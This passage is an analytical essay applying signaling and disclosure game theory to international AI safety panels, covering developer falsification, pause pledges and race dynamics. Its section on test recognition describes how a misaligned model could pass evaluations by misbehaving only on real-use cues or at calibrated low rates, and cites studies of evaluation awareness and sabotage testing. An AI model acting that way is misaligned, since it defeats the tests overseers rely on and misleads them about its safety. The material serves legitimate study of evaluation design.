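| Developer can only conceal | Panel learns everything and clears 60% | Panel clears 67% |

Commitment should make reports more informative if the developer could otherwise lie. If the developer could otherwise withhold information but not lie, commitment should make reports less informative, because without it readers would infer everything from the developer's silence.

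The participants' behavior matched both predictions. Senders who could misreport revealed much more in their public plans than in their private revisions, while senders who could only conceal information revealed less in their plans. Receivers gave more weight to the announced plan when the sender was more committed to it. As commitment increased, receivers got more information when senders could misreport and less when they could only conceal it.

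However, the effects were not the size that theory predicted. With full commitment, receivers should learn the same amount whether senders can misreport or only conceal, but they learned more when senders could only conceal. Some senders were "commitment blind", behaving as though they could not commit. Under commitment, these senders revealed too much when they could only conceal and too little when they could misreport. Fréchette and colleagues see this as another argument for making information hard to misreport. For an AI panel, that means asking for records it can verify even when the developer has filed its test plan in advance.

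Commitment blindness may not protect a panel for long if developers use AI systems to plan their reports. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that stronger models were better at choosing what to reveal to shift a simulated reader's opinion on debate topics. Reinforcement learning brought a small model to a level comparable with large ones. Choosing arguments is different from designing a safety test, but both involve the same incentive to reveal only part of the truth.

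### Falsified results

A developer can also run the agreed test faithfully on a model that misrepresents its product. It might train the model on the test questions, or submit a more cautious version than the one it will release. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) analyse how to design tests when the tested party can falsify the input in this way.

Suppose the panel sets a perfect test, developers know whether their models are safe, and falsifying a result costs a developer 30% of what clearance is worth. If the panel cleared every model that passed, every developer with an unsafe model would falsify, and a pass would not distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If it cleared none, nobody would falsify, and the panel would be wrong to refuse because every model that passed would be safe. In equilibrium, one in six developers with unsafe models falsifies, and the panel clears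 30% of the models that pass. Developers with safe models lose the most, because the panel refuses 70% of their models. On average, the panel gains nothing from the test.

One remedy is a less accurate test that is harder to fake. If a test passes one unsafe model in ten but costs more to falsify than clearance is worth, the panel gains 24 points per 100 models instead of zero. Another remedy is to make a pass worth less. If passing earns only a limited release, with a quarter of the usual benefits and harms, falsifying costs more than it brings in, so nobody does it and the panel gains 15 points. This works only if the panel doesn't upgrade to full release based on the same test, because that would restore the incentive to falsify.

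### When the system recognises the test

Falsification normally requires someone to decide to cheat, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. An AI system might also detect tests and behave better during them, without its developer intending or knowing it. The developer could then commit to a test in good faith and publish a result that means very little.

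In the clearance example, suppose the panel's test would catch every unsafe model that behaved normally, but some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well. If more than one in six unsafe models do this, a pass no longer makes the panel 90% confident that a model is safe, and it should refuse them all. If fewer do, the developer has no reason to fix the problem, because it would itself have chosen a test that passed one in six unsafe models.

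Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give an example in which a company tests an AI coding assistant. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would rather write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant if no test catches a hole, and expects 10,000 real uses. The argument assumes only that the assistant acts as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it understands or wants anything.

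If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it can behave perfectly in the tests and misbehave afterwards. Passing all the tests then leaves the chance that the assistant is misaligned at its starting value of 50%. Naively assuming that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate, say 1% of the time, would instead put that chance at less than one in 20,000.

If a misaligned model can't tell tests from real use, its best policy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it will write about ten security holes in real use. A pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to 27%, which is useful but much weaker evidence than the naive analysis suggests. Running 10,000 tests wouldn't catch it more often, because it would misbehave a tenth as often and still pass 37% of the time. But it would then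 write only about one security hole in real use.

In an intermediate case, 1% of real uses contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and no test does. The assistant then does best by misbehaving only when it sees the sign, so it passes every test and misbehaves in about 100 real uses, however many tests are added. If instead 950 of the 1,000 tests are obviously artificial and real uses carry no sign, only the other 50 tests can catch the assistant. They still do so 63% of the time, but if it passes, it will misbehave about 196 times. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a tester may mistake deliberate harm for an honest error, which lets a strategic system misbehave somewhat without penalty.

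It is uncertain how close current systems are to this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

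A system that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's measure addresses this more directly by looking for signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model look better or worse, and by how much, so readers can't correct for it.

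It isn't obvious whether safety tests make models look better or worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved the results a lot if the description was right and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. The study comes from OpenAI, which benefits from the conclusion that its models behave better in real use than in tests, but the experiment with test descriptions doesn't depend on that comparison.

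A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large and worrying effect from telling a model that it is being tested. A line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed what was being tested as well as the fact that it was a test, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's bare announcement didn't. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

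The difference between those two models is itself a problem for a shared assessment, because the same test may make one country's systems look safer than they are and not another's. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. A comparison across countries could therefore change because one side's models had become better at spotting tests, even if their behavior in use had stayed the same.

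Results that show no problem need the same caution. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. This is less reassuring if the models recognised that they were being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such awareness could undermine evaluations that observe only outward behaviour, and argues for giving evaluators deeper access to models. A panel without that access can still ask the developer to rerun a test with its purpose stated, concealed and misdescribed, and to report all three results.

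## Actions that make a report believable

A panel can learn about a system from records and tests. It also has to judge the country or company behind the system, such as whether that party would stop a dangerous training run or keep its safeguards on when nobody was checking. Anyone can claim to be careful, so the panel needs costly signals, which are actions a careless party wouldn't find worth copying.

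### Costs that differ between the careful and the careless

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from a degree if they can't observe ability. In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group only y/2. Employers offer 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

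Reaching the education standard y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. It costs the less productive group y*, so they don't get the education if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive group y*/2, so they get it as long as y* is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 sorts the groups perfectly.

If education were equally difficult and expensive for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Expense alone therefore proves little; a rich but careless country, for example, can spend as much on an AI safety institute as a rich and careful one.

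Signaling can also be wasteful. If a fifth of applicants belong to the less productive group, employers who couldn't tell the groups apart would pay everyone 1.8. With the lowest education standard that separates the groups, the more productive applicants earn 2 and spend 0.5 on education, leaving them 1.5, and the others earn 1. Everyone is worse off, but a productive applicant who alone skipped the education would earn only 1.

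Now suppose that a country gains 10 if other governments believe it is careful, and that it can open the records of its large computing clusters to them. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.) A careful country loses 4 by opening its records, including the harm from what rivals learn. A careless country would lose 12, because the records would also show training runs that it never declared. The careful country opens its records, for a net gain of 6. The careless country keeps its records closed, because opening them would mean a net loss of 2. The other governments can therefore tell whether a country is careful from whether it opens its records.

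If being believed becomes worth 15, the careless country gains 3 by opening its records too. If every country does so, open records no longer distinguish the careful from the careless. The signal works only while being believed is worth more than 4 and less than 12. Being believed is probably worth most when systems are most dangerous, because other governments are then deciding whether to demand a halt or speed up their own work. The signal may therefore stop working as systems become more dangerous.

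The signal may also fail only partly. Suppose half of all countries are careful, and the others will trust a country only if it is at least 75% likely to be careful. In equilibrium, all the careful countries and a third of the careless ones open their records, and the other governments trust four in five of those that do. A careless country then expects to gain 12 from opening its records, exactly as much as it loses by doing so. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, find the same pattern in a model of two groups that fear attacking each other needlessly. Hostile groups copy a reassuring gesture just often enough that it still barely persuades the other group, and if the gesture is too burdensome, nobody makes it.

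A panel can restore the signal by asking countries to open more records. If opening a third more records raises both countries' losses by a third, the careless country would lose 16 to gain 15, so it stays out. The careful country loses 5.3 and still comes out ahead. Asking for three times the original number of records would also keep the careless country out, but it would reduce the careful country's net gain to 3.

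In these sums, both countries gain equally from being believed. A careless country that intends to exploit the trust may gain more, and if it gains 15 while a careful country gains 10, it will copy the original signal.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, which means spending resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, usually anger from an audience at home. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its global security commitments credible.

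In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, since they face a penalty only if they break their word. But this also raises the risk of war, because a leader with tied hands can't easily back down. Leaders never bluff in the model, though Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

The obvious way for an AI developer to commit itself is to pledge to pause if its systems become too dangerous. Suppose a developer gains 10 from the pledge if people believe it. A careful developer would lose 4 by pausing later and a careless one would lose 12, while either would lose 6 in reputation by breaking the pledge. The careful developer pledges and would pause. The careless one also pledges but breaks its word when the time comes, for a net gain of 4. The penalty for breaking the pledge has to be above 10 to keep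 the careless developer from pledging.

That calculation assumes that the developer is sure to reach the danger level. If the chance is only one in two, the careless developer expects to lose at most 6, half the cost of a pause, so it makes the pledge however large the penalty is. A penalty above 12 would still make it pause if it reached that level, so the panel could rely on the promise without knowing whether the developer was careful. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two functions, commitment and signaling, which earlier work on international relations had often confused. *Foreclosure guarantees*, a term from *Demonstrating Restraint*, are acts that go further than a penalty by making the promise difficult or impossible to break.

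In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two types differ both in when the signaler pays the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaler does next. The other two combinations of timing and dependence give two more types. Installment costs are paid later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid now, but the signaler can recover them by keeping its word, as with a deposit. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies all four types to AI and is the source of the examples in this table.

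| | Due whatever the signaler does | Depends on what the signaler does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk: building facilities to test AI | Reducible: investing in more interpretable models |
| **Paid later** | Installment: accounting for the chips in data centres | Tied hands: a public commitment to test models |

In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other types helped only when the costs were high. That is some reason to try deposits that a developer would forfeit if it broke a safety commitment. In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands worked, but that how much legislators believed them varied a lot with their foreign policy outlook, not with their military or political experience. Governments on a panel may likewise disagree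 about how credible the same signal is.

### When lying has a price

Some reports fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure because the reporter can falsify them, but only at a cost. This lying cost may be the risk of an audit, the work of faking the figures or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and makes it rise faster as the lie gets bigger.

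Take the developer with a bias of 0.12 again. If it reports r when its true level is θ, and the reader responds with a, let its loss be

$$\big(a-(\theta-0.12)\big)^2 + 2\,(r-\theta)^2$$

Each developer gives a weight of 2 to avoiding lies. In equilibrium, most developers understate their risk by 0.06, which is their bias of 0.12 divided by that weight, and the reader adds 0.06 back. For example, a developer with a risk of 0.5 reports 0.44 and gets safeguards of 0.5.

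The inflated report doesn't fool the reader, but the developer still can't do better by telling the truth. If it truthfully reported 0.5, the reader would expect inflation, assume that it was at 0.56 and respond accordingly. If it reported 0.38, it would get lighter safeguards, but the bigger lie would hurt it more than they helped it. Either report would raise its loss from 0.022 to 0.032. Kartik calls this "language inflation", though his senders want to seem higher on the scale, whereas the developer is inflating how safe it is.

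Developers near the bottom of the scale can't understate their risk by the full 0.06, because they can't report less than zero. Those below about 0.09 all report zero, so the reader can't tell them apart. Above that point, the reader can work out each developer's exact risk level. If the weight on lying were 0.25 instead of 2, every developer below 0.44 would report zero. Even so, the reader would learn much more than from cheap talk.

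Countries and companies probably differ in how much they would lose by lying, which makes their numbers hard to compare. If the weight on that loss is 4 for one developer and 2 for another, a report of 0.44 means 0.47 from the first and 0.50 from the second. A panel that applied the same correction to both would be unfair to the first, which is franker.

### Testers, open facilities and staff who can speak

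A company that gives outside testers deep access uses staff time and risks leaks, but its main risk is what the testers might publish. Their findings would do it little damage if its safeguards work and a lot if they don't, so access can separate careful companies from careless ones. But a careless company can appear to do the same by choosing friendly testers, giving them a few days with the public product and keeping a veto over their report, so the terms of access are the informative part.

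Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets some demanding terms for outside review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see its risk report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company's conduct. METR's October review ran on weaker terms, since Anthropic could veto publication. But the policy requires a full review only if a model could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams and the public report omits something important. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met and picks the reviewers.

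Whether a country opens a facility to foreign inspectors can be a misleading sign of how careful it is. A careful country that does military work in the same data centre may lose more by opening it than a careless one that runs only a chatbot there, so the careful country could be the one that refuses. A careless country could also open one site and do its worrying work at another. A single tour is a sunk cost and shows little about the following year. Permanent inspectors are an installment cost and would show more, but Quek notes that a sender may stop incurring such costs, which a country could do here by sending the inspectors home.

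Letting staff speak freely is, in theory, close to an ideal signal, because it does almost no harm to a careful company, whose staff have little to reveal, and could do great harm to a careless one. It also raises lying costs in Kartik's sense, since more people could contradict a false report. In its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to share unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff. A careless company could adopt the same wording and rely on informal pressure, because employees who own shares or want another job in the industry have reasons to keep quiet. A panel can't learn much from an absence of complaints, which might mean that staff have nothing to complain about or that they are afraid.

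Some actions have unintended drawbacks for whoever takes them. CSET gives the example of American statements on "democratic AI", which tie the technology to human rights and privacy. These statements may alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Making them despite those risks is some evidence that the government holds the values, but very little evidence about how safe American systems are. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs of signaling differently from governments. If a company releases a model three months late because it has run short of chips, a foreign government could easily mistake the delay for caution.

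### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

A company that pledges to pause gives up nothing until it reaches the danger level, so a careless company can easily make such a pledge. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

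Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for more capable models, because the strictest security standard would probably need help from national security agencies. The policy adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

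The pledge had never been absolute, because an escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment for the research organisation GovAI, but they think a pause would still have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. In their view, publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable while releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. They were less worried than others about losing the pledge, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their view of the overall policy change became more positive as they studied it, particularly because the new policy introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. On balance, they prefer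 honesty about the company's constraints to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he never believed the policy, so the pledge had conveyed nothing to him and its withdrawal was no surprise.

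The result is mixed as a test of tying hands. The company kept the part of the policy that it could afford. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, although it couldn't show that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, says that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse. But the company gave up the pledge before keeping it would have become very expensive.

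This doesn't show that Anthropic was careless. In the earlier example, a careful developer kept its pledge because pausing lowered its payoff by 4, while breaking its word would have lowered it by 6. If competition raises the loss from pausing to 8, the careful developer breaks its word too, and the panel can't tell it from a careless one. Leaders in Fearon's model face an audience that punishes them for backing down. A company's audience includes investors and customers, many of whom probably wanted the pledge dropped, which may be why the penalty was too small.

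Karnofsky's main objection to the old pledge bears directly on shared assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy would have required the company to slow down or pause unilaterally, which could have badly damaged it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also expects honest risk reports to be easier to write without such consequences. His admission of pressure is partly against the company's interest, but it also supports the change he was defending. If he is right, a pledge to pause makes a company's reports on its own models less believable, even if it makes the company's intentions more believable, because the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

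Critics fear the damage will extend to future promises. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, costly gestures made in private reduce the risk of conflict, but if they can become public, one conspicuous failure can cause lasting distrust on both sides. Anthropic made its pledge publicly, and according to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

The new policy still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it concedes it will often lack the information to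 tell. It had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. A shared assessment that established which companies were ahead and whose safeguards worked would make these promises much harder to evade.

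## What rivals do with an honest report

A panel that receives truthful reports knows more, but so do the reporters' rivals, who may react by slowing down, speeding up or attacking. Whether honesty lowers the danger depends on how they react. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Learning who is ahead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a fixed research capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance k is x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

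$$P(\text{1 wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_1-k_2)}}$$

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. When m is very large, the smallest lead wins.

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes the disaster. Each state values a safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is *enmity*, or how much the state minds losing to this rival.

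Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each state knows only its own. In the third, each knows both. An assessment that published each state's capability would move the two states from the second situation to the third.

Publication leads rivals to take less risk if they learn that they are far apart, and more if they learn that they are close. This is easiest to see when even the smallest lead wins. If η = 0.9 and the leader's capability is 0.45 above the laggard's, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. The laggard won't go lower, because winning at 0.05 is worth 0.05 to it, and so is losing to a leader that succeeds half the time (0.1 × 0.5). The leader can therefore be 0.45 safer than the laggard and still win, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead were only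 0.09, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 90%. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader would take no risk at all.

If each state knows only its own capability, its safety level in this extreme race is that capability divided by 1.9. Strong states are therefore careful, and the danger comes from races between two weak ones. When capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 30% with private information and 38% with public information. If the range is 0 to 1 instead, publication slightly lowers the chance of disaster, from 65% to 63%.

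Publication is safer in a less decisive race, where luck matters more. Cutting corners gives less advantage there, and close rivals who can see each other's capabilities become much more careful, while states that can't see them respond less. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η = 0.9, publication reduces the danger when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and increases it above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the path becomes clear. An honest report that would calm rivals early in a race could therefore alarm them near the end.

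States that don't know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because a state that thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind has little reason to gamble. Few states know that little about themselves, but the finding suggests that even a test whose results go only to the country tested can raise the risk.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the extreme case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where the best performer is certain to win. They found that knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger when the rivals are bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues get that result only when the race is decisive enough. Their basic model, like the earlier one, assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's work cause one too, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the danger rises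 in all three situations. This version fits AI better because a developer that is behind still runs its own systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An honest Soviet report would have given Washington less reason to hurry. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a public and truthful demonstration in a close race, and it pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

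### Why a weaker country may refuse inspection

Rivals can also exploit a report of weakness. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a small power that may try to build weapons of mass destruction and a big power that may attack it. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so the small power's only reasons for refusing them are strategic.

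Suppose the big power's leader has a 30% chance of being a dove, who never attacks, a 10% chance of being a hawk, who always attacks, and a 60% chance of being an opportunist. An opportunist gains 2 by attacking the small power if it is unarmed and loses 8 if it is armed, and so holds back if the chance that it is armed is above 20%. The small power loses 10 if attacked while unarmed and 5 if attacked while armed. It loses 1 by starting a weapons programme, which succeeds half the time.

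If inspectors always publish the truth, hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed small power, and only hawks attack an armed one. Starting a programme lowers the small power's payoff by 1 but cuts its expected loss by 3.25, so it always starts one, and half the time it ends up armed.

If the small power refuses all inspections, the opportunist has to guess whether it is armed. In equilibrium the small power starts a programme only 40% of the time, so the chance that it is armed is 20%. At that chance, opportunists are indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and half of them attack. The small power does better than it would under inspection because doubt deters some attacks. Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way. After telling his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies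 to attack.

An armed small power doesn't show its weapons, even though the logic of unraveling implies that it should do so to deter the opportunists. There is a small chance that its leader is reckless and might pass weapons to terrorists. A reckless leader values weapons more, so the big power would take a display as a sign of recklessness and attack. The big power can verify the weapons but not the intentions behind them, and seeing the weapons changes its beliefs about those intentions.

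Cheap talk can lead the small power to admit inspectors. Suppose the big power first sends either a tough message or a conciliatory one. Opportunists want to know whether the small power is armed, so most of them send the tough message. The small power responds by starting a weapons programme and admitting inspectors if the programme succeeds. Doves and hawks won't use the information and would rather face an unarmed country, so they send the conciliatory message. One opportunist in six also sends the conciliatory message and then attacks.

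| Arrangement | Chance the small power is armed | Small power's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections always | 50% | 4.75 |
| Inspections after a tough message | 30% | 5.00 |
| No inspections | 20% | 4.00 |

The ranking of the small power's losses depends on the numbers. With some other numbers, secrecy hurts the small power, because opportunists sometimes attack an armed country by mistake. If hawks were as common as doves here, the conciliatory message would reassure nobody. If weapons cost so much that the small power wouldn't build them even under inspection, the big power would gain nothing by tolerating secrecy.

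In AI, the equivalent of an attack might be sabotage, a chip embargo or a rush to secure a lead. A lagging country could then refuse a panel access to hide that it is weaker than the panel suspects, and compulsory inspection could push it into a crash programme. This argument holds only if AI capability works as a deterrent, which is more plausible for offensive cyber tools than for most other systems.

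### Doubts that talk doesn't remove

Two governments that would both prefer restraint can still fail to achieve it. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) ask what happens when rivals are slightly unsure about the situation they share. In some situations each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in others it would rather pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

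Suppose a number measures the situation, and racing is always the better choice when it is zero or less. One government's reading of the number is exact, and the other's may be off by up to 1. Each will pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to pause. A government with a reading below −1 is sure that racing is better, so it races. A government with a reading of −0.9 sees only a 55% chance that its rival's reading is above −1, so it races too, as does every government with a reading below −0.8. Because those governments race, a government needs a reading of at least −0.6 to be confident enough to pause, and the cut-off keeps rising in steps of 0.2. After 255 steps it reaches 50, so governments race even when both are certain that a mutual pause is best and certain that the other is certain of it. Halving the possible error halves the size of each step, but the cut-off still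 keeps rising.

Real governments don't reason through 255 steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. The result also depends on each side demanding more than 50% confidence. If 40% were enough, a mutual pause could be an equilibrium.

Diplomacy doesn't help in the cases they solve. A government wants its rival to pause whatever it intends to do itself, so it will say anything that encourages a pause. They prove that talk fails if only one side can speak and has a limited number of messages, or if each side can choose between two messages and both have to be more than about seven-eighths sure of the other. They have no general result, and suspect that costly signals would often work. Baliga and Sjöström found in 2004 that talk can reduce the risk of an arms race when each side is unsure of the other's private cost of arming.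 Governments with different costs then want different things from the conversation, so their words are informative.

A shared assessment has an advantage over diplomacy here. The chain starts because each government has its own private reading. If both governments accepted a single published finding, and each knew the other accepted it, the chain wouldn't start and a mutual pause could be an equilibrium. A finding that each side privately discounted wouldn't have this effect.

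### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front won a prize, but risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

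From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict choices. Neither prediction held. (They added the 10% group later.)

They then looked at how each choice depended on the state of the race. In the simplest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

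The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. Even that result barely reached significance (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the simpler regressions, position made no significant difference.

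The players always saw each other's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. A setback also hurt only the winner, unlike an AI disaster that hurts everyone. The experiment's most useful result suggests that people copy what they see a rival do. If governments do the same, an honest report that one country has dropped or kept a safeguard could lead others to follow.

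### When rivals would rather pause

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster is no worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse, and examines when two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, rather than race to build it. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Two of the paper's researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

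The formulas give the cost of catastrophe at which a state prefers to pause, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, they are:

| Technological uncertainty σ | Cost needed if the rival pauses | Cost needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas it plays the same role as luck in the earlier model, with σ = 0.1 corresponding to a decisiveness of 10 and σ = 0.2 to 5. If both states put the cost at 1, a mutual pause is stable when σ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1. A truthful report that made the route to superintelligence clearer could therefore make a pause unstable. Roussel and colleagues also expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make pausing more attractive, but they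 haven't modelled this.

Learning of a gap can do harm here. Suppose σ is 0.1, both states put the cost of catastrophe at 2, and both believe they are level. Each would pause if it expected the other to. Then an honest report shows one is ahead by 0.2. The leader still wants to pause, but the laggard does better by racing, because it can catch up with a leader that is standing still. It has a 38% chance of winning, which creates about a 6% chance of catastrophe. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, news of a wide gap makes rivals safer.

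News about danger itself has a similar effect in both models. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is always easier to sustain when losing control is seen as more harmful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become safer as states see disaster as more harmful. A finding about how dangerous the technology is should therefore be safer to publish than a ranking of who is ahead.

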